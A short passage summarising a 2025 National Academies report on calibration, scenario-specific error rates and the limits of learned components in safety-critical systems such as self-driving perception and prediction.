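The 2025 National Academies report says that learned components need to provide calibrated uncertainty, but that calibration always rests on an assumed mix of conditions in use. Engineers should therefore measure error rates and calibration separately in each scenario, and demand lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. A separate team should collect the data for these checks.

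The report also suggests updating the calibration during operation. This is practical for predicted movements, because the actual paths of cars and pedestrians become known within seconds. It is harder for missed pedestrians, because the system may never record them. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.
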